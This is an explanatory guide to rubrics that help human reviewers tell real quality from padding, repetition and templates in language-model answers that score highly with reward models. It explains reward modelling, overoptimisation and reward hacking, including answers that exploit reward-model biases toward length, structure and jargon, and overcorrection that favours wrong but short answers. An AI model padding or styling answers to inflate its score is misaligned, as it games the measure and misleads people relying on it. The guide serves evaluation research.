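# Telling real quality from verbosity and templates in high-reward model answers: rubrics for human reviewers

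## Why answers with high reward scores need human review

Developers train large language models in stages. In a late stage, the model answers many questions, each answer receives a number called the reward score, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. When a question has a checkable solution, such as a sum, a program can supply the score. Most requests, including those for advice, explanations and summaries, have no such check, so the score comes from a second model that imitates human judgment or from a model that applies a list of written criteria.

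Answers with reward scores near the top (high-reward answers) are often good, but they are also often long, repetitive or built on a template. Reviewers cannot tell from the score alone whether an answer earned it through content or through padding, meaning passages that could be cut without losing anything. People have to read the answers to find out, and they disagree when they have no shared instructions. A rubric gives them written criteria, with scoring rules, to apply to each answer. Writing a good rubric is easier for someone who knows how reward scores are produced and what kinds of answers score highest.

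### How a reward model learns from people's choices

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to train one, using summaries of Reddit posts. Reviewers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The team trained a reward model to predict those picks, then used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to train the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

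Predicting the picks rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to the reward score r, and this becomes

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

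An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being picked, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' picks as probable as possible. The formula includes which answer reviewers picked but not why, so if they picked the longer summary more often than not, a reward model that adds points for length predicts their picks better than one that doesn't.

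Stiennon's team had reviewers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger reward model did so for 82.8% of all edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improving edit also made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

A rubric can also supply the reward directly. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a grading model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This shows what the score is based on, but answers can grow longer under this method too, as a later section describes.

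### Pushing the score up

Two methods are commonly used to get high-scoring answers from a language model. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning trains the model to give high-scoring answers on the first attempt. Both methods use the reward score as a proxy for quality, and both are subject to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

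Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell, both with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the change in gold score fits R = d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to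 N = 60,000.

The gold judge there was a machine, but Stiennon and colleagues had already shown that people see the same decline, at least in summaries. Reviewers liked the summaries more after light optimisation, then less as optimisation continued, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

More human data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a far larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

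This failure is usually called reward hacking. The score rises because answers exploit a flaw in the scoring, and quality does not rise with it. Many writers use "over-optimisation" to mean the same thing, but Aouad and colleagues define it as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward. Reward hacking requires no intent, despite its name. Even best-of-N, which involves no further training, favours answers with whatever the reward model overvalues.

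The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, and of length in particular, the most common form of reward hacking. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Singhal and colleagues tried a reward based only on length, and it reproduced most of the improvement that training on human preferences had brought in chat models. Either most of that improvement was just added length, or the evaluation that measured it also favored longer answers.

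### What selection does to the top scores

A small calculation shows why high-reward answers are a special population and not just better versions of ordinary ones. Suppose every answer has a quality Q and an amount of padding P, and the reward model scores it

R = Q + 0.5 × P

Suppose also that Q and P are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then, in the whole pool of answers, knowing how much padding an answer has doesn't help predict its quality.

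The variance of R is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, so the average reward of the top 1% of answers is 2.665 × 1.118 = 2.98. For each point of reward, expected quality rises by 1/1.25 = 0.8 and expected padding by 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Multiplying these rates by 2.98 gives the averages below. The spreads and the correlation follow from the same assumptions.

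| | All answers | Top 1% by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0 | 2.4 |
| Average padding | 0 | 1.2 |
| Spread of quality (standard deviation) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spread of padding (standard deviation) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Correlation of quality and padding | 0 | −0.76 |

Selecting answers by reward gives an average quality of 2.4, not far below the 2.67 that selecting on quality itself would give. But the selected answers are also heavily padded, and among them more padding goes with lower quality. At any fixed reward r, quality equals r − 0.5 × P, so of two answers with the same score, the more padded one is always worse. Quality also varies only about half as much among the top answers as in the whole pool, while padding varies nearly as much. Reviewers who have learned from ordinary answers that length is harmless, or even a mild sign of quality, will bring the wrong habit to these answers.

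This model is a simplification, because real reward models do not just add quality and padding with a fixed weight. Quality and padding are also unlikely to be independent, because a writer with more to say often writes more, and padding can itself make an answer worse. The averages of 1.2 and 2.4 depend on independence and on the bell curves, but the comparison at equal reward holds for any distribution, as long as the reward is only quality plus a positive amount for padding. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also splits a misspecified reward into a true and a spurious component.

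The example is also too optimistic. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of it, in which the expected true reward rises with the proxy score at a rate set by the true reward's share of the total variance (0.8 here). More selection would then always improve quality, though by less than the score rises. But their own curves turned downward, so there must have been another cause. They suspect that optimisation pushed the answers outside the range the reward model had seen in training. They give the example of length, where longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the reward model then keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

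*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes another way that results can decline. When questions have right and wrong answers, best-of-N succeeds only if the top-scoring right answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores spread more widely. Selection helps with few samples because the averages decide the outcome, but with many samples the extremes decide it and the wrong answers win. The crossover comes at roughly N = exp(m²/(2s²)), where m is the gap between the averages and s is the gap between the standard deviations. If m is 1 and s is 0.3, that is about 260 samples.

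A scoring method therefore needs to be most accurate at the top. In their theoretical analysis, Zhang and colleagues find that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the damage, while a reward that ranks only the best tenth correctly and misgrades the rest comes close to the ideal at moderate optimisation. When they trained a model with rubrics written from the question alone, its answers beat those of a stronger reference model 31.3% of the time on general questions. With rubrics refined by asking what separated several pairs of already excellent answers, the figure was 39.7%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the gain shows better agreement with GPT-4.1 and not necessarily with people.

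### People and models on the same pairs

Testing whether reward models score padded answers higher requires pairs of answers that differ in padding and little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, structure (chiefly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had the model GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, for instance to make it longer and change nothing else, and then rewrite the result to weaken that feature again. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original, because any rewriting leaves traces of its own and both answers in a fair pair should carry them.

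Each feature had 100 pairs, and the majority of three human judgments decided each pair. Paid online reviewers judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required specialist knowledge. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three general-purpose language models judged them.

The reward models scored the verbose version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. Across all features, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The average correlation between a feature's strength and the choices was −0.12 for people, a slight dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model.

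The 89.5% figure is the most striking but the least worrying, because people liked the structured versions about as much as the reward models did, and structure had the lowest rate of conflict of the five features. Conflict was highest for jargon and vagueness, where reward models and people disagreed on more than half the pairs. Length falls in between, but the reviewers often disagreed with each other about it. Their agreement score for length was 71.9%, which counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, and excludes ties and three-way splits. Since the lowest possible score is 66.7%, only about one verdict in six was unanimous. Some of the conflict over length would therefore occur even with a perfect reward model. The gap between the reward models' 60.1% and the reviewers' 33.7% is harder to explain this way, because random disagreement among reviewers would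 pull their figure towards 50%, not below it.

The reward models seem to have turned a modest preference in their training data into a stronger one. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four models, reviewers choosing between a structured and an unstructured answer picked the structured one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The experiment covers only single questions in English with artificial rewrites, so it is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size in everyday use.

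Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the padded or otherwise inflated answer lost. The average rate of conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the rate for structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the models had already matched people on structure and the retraining overcorrected them.

### When the correction goes too far

Newer reward models show the same overshoot on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one, averaging 477 words. A sound reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer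 higher.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, favors longer answers. It did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, and did well only when the right answer was also the longer one. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, tend to favor shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a right but wordy answer below a wrong, shorter one in over 40% of cases. It may be reasonable to mark down the wordier of two correct answers, but brevity shouldn't outweigh correctness, and a rubric with a heavy penalty for padding could lead reviewers to make the same mistake.

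The old bias has not disappeared either. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on style-conflict pairs drawn from human votes, and one of the recent Skywork models agreed with the human choice only 22.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Editing another reward model to depend less on style reduced unnecessary verbosity both in best-of-N selection and in training. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether length raised or lowered it.

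A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still do harm elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy dropped on open factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. The paper calls this outcome bias substitution, in which pressure moves to another superficial feature, and distinguishes it from overcorrection, in which true quality falls without such a shift. It also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish either outcome from a real success. Doing so requires examining answers from the retrained model and tracking several features at once, along with correctness. Lamparth and colleagues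 surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had been reported with this evidence.

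## Length, verbosity, repetition, templates and information density

Length is a count of words, characters or tokens, which a program can compute without knowing the question. Whether an answer is too long depends on its content and its reader. The reward models described above erred in both directions because they used length as a substitute for that judgment. Reviewers may do the same unless their rubric separates length from the faults that often come with it.

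| Term | Meaning | What a reviewer needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The number of words, characters or tokens | The answer |
| Verbosity | More words than the content and the reader's need call for | The answer, the question and a known reader |
| Padding | Passages that a writer could delete without loss to the reader | The answer, the question and a known reader |
| Repetition | The same words or the same point occurring again within one answer | The answer |
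| Templating | The same wording, sentence pattern or layout recurring across answers to different questions | A set of answers |
| Information density | The amount of relevant, distinct content relative to length | The answer, the question and a known reader |
| Vagueness | Broad statements without the detail that would make them useful | The answer and the question |

Padding is the easiest kind of verbosity to mark, because a reviewer can strike out the passage and see whether anything is missing. Other verbosity is in the phrasing of a sentence, so there is no passage to strike out. For example, "The shop is not in a position to be open on Sundays" can be shortened from twelve words to five as "The shop closes on Sundays."

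Researchers define verbosity differently. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) calls an answer verbose if and only if it could be compressed into fewer tokens without changing its meaning. This definition covers restatement and wordy phrasing, but as a yes-or-no test it makes nearly every answer verbose, because a careful editor can cut a word or two from almost any paragraph. It also misses irrelevant sentences that add new information, because cutting them would change the meaning.

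Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure verbosity against a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. An answer's score is the number of characters by which it exceeds that baseline, or zero if it is no longer. They argue that a length count without a baseline mixes needed content with excess. They wrote baselines for 304 prompts where a short reply is clearly enough: unclear messages such as "help", questions with a single short answer, and requests for one line of code. They rewrote or dropped a prompt if they kept disagreeing about its minimal answer, and many requests for advice would fail this requirement for agreement.

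Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, inspected 300 answers and settled on six categories of content: the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation, conversational remarks, redundant information and irrelevant information. Two of the researchers then marked passages in 500 answers, mostly to factual questions, by models from 2023 and 2024. The minimal answer took up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, irrelevant information 18%, explanation 11.5% and conversational remarks 5%.

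If those shares add up to 100%, only about 2% is left for redundant text. That probably understates how much models repeat themselves, because the team used a setting that discourages repetition and classified looping strings of tokens as "irrelevant". The two markers also disagreed most about the "redundant" category, often because a passage mixed old and new information.

One of their examples shows how much definitions can differ. Asked for the capital of France, a model replies "Paris" and adds that it is a centre of art and culture. Poddar and colleagues class the addition as helpful, but the scoring rule of Borisov and colleagues counts every character of it as excess. A reviewer can't tell which is right from the question alone, because the person asking might be doing a crossword or planning a holiday.

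### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks for the best way to keep bread fresh. Here are four invented answers.

Answer A, long and dense:

> It's best to keep bread at room temperature rather than in the fridge, where it goes stale faster. Paper keeps the crust crisp, and plastic keeps it soft. A crusty loaf is at its best for a day or two. You can slice what you won't eat by then, freeze it in a sealed bag, and toast the slices straight from the freezer. If a loaf has gone hard but has no mould, a few minutes in a hot oven will soften it.

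Answer B, long and padded:

> Great question! Storing bread properly can make a real difference to how fresh it stays. The best way to keep bread fresh is to store it at room temperature. Keeping it at room temperature, rather than in the fridge, will help it to stay fresh for longer. It's also worth knowing that you can freeze any bread you don't plan to eat soon. In summary, store your bread at room temperature instead of in the fridge, and freeze whatever you won't be eating soon. I really hope this helps!

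Answer C, short and templated:

> Short answer: Room temperature, not the fridge. Why it matters: Cold makes bread go stale faster. Pro tip: Freeze what you won't eat within two days.

Answer D, vague without repeating itself:

> How long bread keeps depends on the kind of loaf, what went into it and the climate you live in. Storage matters too, and so does packaging. Every household has its own habits, and a good routine takes time to find. A little care goes a long way towards cutting waste.

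Answer A makes nine useful points: room temperature, paper for a crisp crust, plastic for a soft one, no fridge, why the fridge is bad for bread, how long a crusty loaf lasts, freezing the rest, toasting from frozen, and reviving a hard loaf. Another reader might split these further and count eleven. The table counts points the same way for all four answers. Its last column compares each answer with a minimal 16-word answer: "Keep it at room temperature, not in the fridge, and freeze what you won't eat soon."

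| Answer | Words | Useful points | Points per 100 words | Words beyond the minimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 9 | 10.1 | 73 |
| B | 89 | 3 | 3.4 | 73 |
| C | 26 | 5 | 19.2 | 10 |
| D | 51 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

A and B are equally long, so length alone can't separate them. Subtracting the length of a minimal answer doesn't help, because the extra 73 words count the same whether they explain how to revive a hard loaf or wish the reader well. Borisov and colleagues' method works on their prompts because nobody who asks for one line of code needs the extra material, but someone asking about bread may well want it.

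The 16-word version contains everything useful in B, so about four fifths of B is padding. Much of that padding is repetition, since the advice about room temperature appears three times and the advice about freezing twice. But a reviewer who looks only for repeated points will miss "Great question!", which is padding that appears only once.

C has the highest density of the four, nearly twice that of A, but it leaves out the choice between paper and plastic and what to do with a hard loaf. The answer "Not in the fridge" would be denser still, with one point in four words. Density falls whenever a writer adds a point that takes more words than average, even if the reader wanted it. Rewarding density alone would push answers towards single sentences, so a rubric also needs a criterion for whether the answer covers what the reader needs.

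D is the hardest to catch. Its sentences are true, none repeats another, and an editor could shorten them only a little without changing their meaning, but they don't help anyone store bread. Bharadwaj and colleagues built this fault into their test pairs by asking a model to touch on a wider range of aspects "without providing enough detail about them". For the opposite version, they asked for more depth on the aspect most relevant to the question, at roughly the same length. A concrete answer to the bread question need not be longer than D. The first three sentences of A make six useful points in 48 words, three fewer than D.

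### Why one answer cannot establish a template

Nothing in C proves that it follows a template. Three labelled sentences are a reasonable way to answer a simple question. The label "templated" becomes justified when the same model, asked how often to water a cactus, replies:

> Short answer: When the soil is dry, not on a schedule. Why it matters: Wet roots rot. Pro tip: Push a wooden stick into the soil to check.

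Reviewers can spot repetition within a single answer, but they need to have seen several answers to identify a template. Those who have read hundreds may recognise "Pro tip" at once because they remember it from other answers. A new reviewer reading the same text has no grounds for the same verdict.

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) define a template as a run of part-of-speech tags (noun, verb, adjective and so on) that occurs at least τ times in a collection of texts, where the analyst picks τ to suit the size of the collection. They searched for runs of four to eight tags. One seven-tag run matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", although the only word they share is "a".

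The formal definition of a template allows all the repeats to fall inside one long text, so an analyst testing for templates across answers has to count how many different answers contain the pattern. Of 500 film-review summaries by the model OLMo-7B, 103 contained a verb followed by "a", two adjectives joined by "and", and a noun, as in "creates a unique and intense viewing experience". That sentence would look ordinary to someone who read only the summary containing it. Shaib and colleagues list the need for an entire representative corpus as a limitation of their method.

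Reviewers can read batches of answers, though not a whole corpus. If 103 of 500 answers contain a pattern, a reviewer who reads five answers picked at random has about a 27% chance of seeing it at least twice. The chance rises to 64% with ten answers and 94% with twenty. Two sightings are the minimum for noticing a pattern, and part-of-speech patterns are harder to notice than a label such as "Pro tip". A question about templating therefore belongs on a form that covers a batch of one model's answers to different questions, because asking it about a single answer encourages reviewers to guess.

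### Cases that test the definitions

Deliberate repetition can help the reader. Instructions for cleaning a bathroom might warn at the top never to mix bleach with vinegar, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and warn again at the step that uses vinegar. The second warning isn't padding, because people who skip to that step would otherwise miss it. A third warning in a closing summary, after the cleaning is finished, is much harder to defend. A reviewer who takes away a point for every repeated statement will mark down the useful warning along with the useless one. It is better to judge each repetition by what the reader would lose without it.

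Fixed layouts can also help. A cook wants every recipe to list the ingredients first and then the steps in order, and a doctor reading a clinical note wants the medication list where it was last time. These templates help readers find things faster. How common templates are depends heavily on the genre. Shaib and colleagues looked for templates of six tags in human-written texts and found at least one in 46.4% of film-review summaries and 36.0% of news summaries. The figure was 83.3% for Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments, because the genre is formulaic. Language models averaged 88.3% in that genre, so a high template rate there is weak evidence of whether a text is good.

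A text can also combine a useful template with padding. Search Engine Journal reports that John Mueller of Google warned about filler, meaning low-quality content added to make a page longer, and that recipe sites prompted the warning. A recipe's fixed list of ingredients saves the cook time, but the story above it may not. A single criterion for "formulaic or padded writing" would give such a page one score, although the template should raise it and the padding should lower it.

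Reviewers can't tell from the answer alone whether background information is padding. Suppose someone asks what an HbA1c of 6.1% means, and the answer begins by explaining that HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. A patient who has just opened a test result needs that sentence, but for a doctor it is padding. An answer's verbosity and information density both depend on what the reader already knows. If the rubric doesn't describe the reader, each reviewer will imagine one, and two careful reviewers can give opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

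### The taxonomy of AI "slop"

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to sort such complaints into categories. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI system. The researchers asked 19 experts to define it and list its characteristics. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, and the rest in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Only 11 had come across the word in this sense before. The researchers grouped the replies into codes, had copy-editors try them out, and ended with seven codes under three themes.

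| Theme | Final code | What the codebook covers | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Wordy text with little information, generic statements, filler | 5 |
| | Relevance | Content that misses the question or adds nothing to it | 9 |
| Information quality | Factuality | Incorrect, fabricated or misleading claims | 7 |
| | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
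| Style quality | Structure | Repetition | 7 |
| | | Templatedness | 2 |
| | Coherence | Poor organisation, text that is hard to follow | 6 |
| | Tone | Unnatural language | 4 |
| | | Verbosity | 5 |
| | | Needlessly complex words | 1 |
| | | A voice that doesn't suit the context | 3 |

The codebook puts several notions that this section separates under the same code. Repetition and templating both fall under Structure. Verbosity falls under Tone, with stiff phrasing and jargon, although the codebook defines it as excessive wordiness relative to the information conveyed, which is nearly the opposite of density. It defines low density as text that is "verbose but conveys little actual information". Vagueness initially had its own code, but the team merged it into Density.

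The codebook's examples help somewhat in telling density and verbosity apart. A density problem can be a lack of content, as in its sentence about "today's fast-paced modern world", and answer D has much the same problem. A verbosity problem can be clear content in too many words, as in its 36-word sentence about a carefully prepared beverage that means "I enjoyed the coffee". But a copy-editor could equally well defend any of three codes for the closing summary in answer B: filler (Density), a redundant statement (Structure) or excess wordiness (Tone).

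The codebook's example of templatedness is a run of sentences in one text, each naming a scientist and a university and then reporting what the scientist found. This report calls that repetition of a sentence pattern. The copy-editors judged one text at a time, so they could hardly have marked patterns that recur across texts.

Five professional copy-editors, all with at least 15 years' experience, took part in a pilot, and three of them went on to the main study. The news articles they read averaged 871 words and included human-written originals, AI versions written from the same headlines, and AI versions meant to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. The question-answering passages averaged 55 words, and language models had written them from retrieved web pages in reply to real search queries. Each copy-editor marked 71 articles and 41 passages, some of them shared with the other two.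 They first read the whole text and decided whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty parts and labelled each with at least one code. They agreed poorly on the overall verdict, and software predicted it only modestly better than chance.

The team then tested which codes went with a verdict of slop, using logistic regression, a method that estimates how each of several features changes the odds of a yes. Over all the texts, each of the seven codes raised the odds. Relevance had the largest coefficient at 0.06, followed by Density and Tone at 0.05, which is too close to rank them with any confidence. Separating the two kinds of text gave a clearer contrast:

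- In news articles, the significant predictors were Density, Relevance, Tone, Coherence and Bias.
- In question-answering passages, the strongest predictors were Factuality and Structure.

The difference makes sense because a 55-word passage has little room for padding, and a reader who wants a fact cares most about whether it's right. But the copy-editors marked only 192 faults in the passages, compared with 1,520 in the news articles, so a real effect of Density on short answers could have gone undetected.

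Because the codes were merged, these results don't show how much repetition, templating and verbosity each matter. Structure predicted the verdict on short answers, but this could be due to repeated statements or formulaic layouts. In the one Structure example that Shaib and colleagues print as marked by all three copy-editors, the fault was repeated text. Tone predicted the verdict on news articles, which could be due to any of its four parts.

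Texts with more highlighted faults were more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the passages. But the copy-editors gave their verdict before highlighting faults, and someone who has just called an article slop may look harder for faults in it. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments on separate criteria.

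The copy-editors also weighed the codes differently. In the news articles, Density, Relevance, Factuality and Bias significantly predicted one copy-editor's verdicts, and Density alone predicted another's. No code significantly predicted the third's. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the copy-editors converge on verbosity as a core sign of slop, but this holds for only two of the three, and only if Density is taken as a measure of verbosity. A rubric that scores density and verbosity separately would show whether reviewers object to too little content or too many words.

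### Preference as desirability plus information

The slop codes list faults, but a reviewer who compares two answers also has to weigh faults against content. In 2024, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed to split the quality of an answer into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

Here x is the question, z is the answer, and a particular judge assesses both parts. D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but by definition not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate it by conditional entropy, which measures how much information in the answer can't be predicted from the question. Adding D and H is an assumption that they set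 out to support by experiment.

Their judge, GPT-4, compared altered answers with its own ordinary answers to 805 instructions, so an unaltered answer wins 50% of the time. Answers repeated three times, which adds length but no information, won less than half their comparisons. So did answers full of trivia and tangents, although their entropy was about the same as the originals'. As expected, win rates rose with the amount of information, from 16.0% for concise answers to 65.8% for detailed ones. Human judges comparing the same answers produced similar figures, 10.8% and 61.6%. The repeated answers did much better with a weaker judge, Llama3-8B, so the penalty for empty repetition depends on the judge.

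Another result from Hu and colleagues fits their formula less well. They had GPT-4 write answers in five length bands and compared each with the ordinary answers. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers under 200 words to 71.2% for those of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for those of 800 to 1,000 words, even though entropy kept rising. They attribute the drop to a loss of desirability in overlong answers. That is plausible, but it means desirability depends on length, which their definition rules out. Because the formula is a sum, it also implies that enough extra information can make up for a wrong answer, which few reviewers would accept.

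The split works well for the first two of the four bread answers, judging by reasoning rather than calculated entropies. A has high desirability and a lot of information. B is as long as A but has roughly the information mass of its 16-word version, and its repetition should lower its desirability somewhat, as it did for the pasted copies. A therefore ranks above B.

D is a harder case because each sentence adds something new, so its entropy need not be low, and it is not wrong, inconsistent or offensive. Its score can fall only because it doesn't address the question, so desirability has to include relevance, which Hu and colleagues do use in their experiments. Entropy measures what is new in a text, whether or not it is useful to the reader, while a reviewer counting useful points would give D none.

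C should score lower than A on information and higher than D on desirability. Its template doesn't affect either score, because Hu and colleagues define both for a single answer, so C would score the same even if every other answer from that model also ended with a "Pro tip".

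## How far length and style sway human reviewers

Human reviewers often give longer texts higher scores. Length may be a fair sign of quality, because a writer needs words to develop an argument or cover a topic. Or reviewers may be biased towards length and give extra credit even for words that add nothing. Telling reviewers in a rubric to distrust length would make their scores more accurate if they have this bias, but less accurate if length is a fair sign of quality.

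A correlation between length and score doesn't show whether reviewers reward length itself or the content that comes with it. Suppose every 30 words in a set of answers add one useful point. A reviewer who counts only useful points and a reviewer who counts only words will rank those answers in the same order. They will disagree only when an answer has more or less content than its length predicts, so the best test is to lengthen a text without adding content and see whether its score rises. Two weaker tests use texts as people wrote them. One checks whether length still predicts scores among writers of equal ability. The other compares texts of equal quality and different length, but it needs a measure of quality that length hasn't already influenced.

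### Essay marking

Examiners tended to give longer essays higher scores long before reward models existed. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found a correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score, which means length accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variation in scores. Two studies that compared experienced and novice reviewers found a slightly stronger correlation among the experienced ones.

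Fleckenstein and colleagues' first study used 2,389 essays that upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland wrote in English in 30 minutes. Two trained reviewers from the Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL English test, scored each essay from 0 to 5. The researchers also had four measures of each student's English: a school grade, a reading test, a listening test and the student's opinion of their own writing. If long essays scored well only because better students write more, length should have stopped predicting scores once the analysis included these measures.

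Differences in students' proficiency did not fully explain the link between length and scores. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. The standardised coefficient for length was 0.59 without controlling for proficiency and 0.41 after controlling for it. Among students of equal measured proficiency, 100 extra words went with about 0.36 extra points.

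Some of the extra 24 percentage points may be fair, even though they look like bias, because the indicators describe the student and not the essay. A student with average English who thinks of a third argument will write a longer and better essay, and a listening test would not capture that. The scoring guide also rewards well-developed ideas and specific examples, which take more words. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of proficiency was incomplete.

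In the second study, 84 trainee teachers used the same guide to score 45 of the same essays. The 45 covered every combination of three expert scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths (up to 261 words, 262 to 318, and 319 or more). Each trainee scored nine, one from each combination. Since all three length groups had the same expert scores, trainees who agreed with the experts would have given the groups the same average.

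| Expert score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees gave long essays lower scores than short ones, mainly when the essays were weak. The paper reports effect sizes of d = 4.52 for quality, 0.94 for length and 0.89 for their interaction. Usually d is the number of standard deviations between two averages, but these values match a conversion from the test statistics, which can produce much larger numbers. The raw difference in average score between short and long essays is 0.41 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual scores.

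The trainees may have undervalued length, or the experts may have overvalued it. If the experts gave points for length itself, a short essay with a score of 3 must have been better in other ways than a long essay with a 3, just as the more padded of two answers with equal reward scores is worse. Trainees who ignored length would then prefer the short essay. At the first study's rate of 0.36 points per 100 words, a difference of about 115 words would produce the whole 0.41-point gap, and the cut-offs for the groups make a difference of that size plausible. But expert bias toward length wouldn't explain why the gap was 0.84 points for the weakest essays and only 0.19 for the others.

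Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners are less biased than trained reviewers, so they treat the experts' preference for length as at least partly justified. That argument is hard to reconcile with their own finding from the literature that experience may strengthen the link between length and scores. Their claim that the value of length depends on the task is more convincing. A student who writes more in a timed foreign-language essay has shown fluency, whereas a long email may just be rambling. A language model can produce another 200 words without a student's effort, so the length of its answers is much less informative than the length of an exam essay.

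### Padding that adds nothing

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested the effect of length experimentally. They took ten referee reports on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, and lengthened them from an average of 268 words to 755. To avoid improving the reports, they repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the multiple-choice ratings as text. They then randomly assigned 458 researchers, who knew the field but had not seen the reports before, to judge either the original or the padded version of one report.

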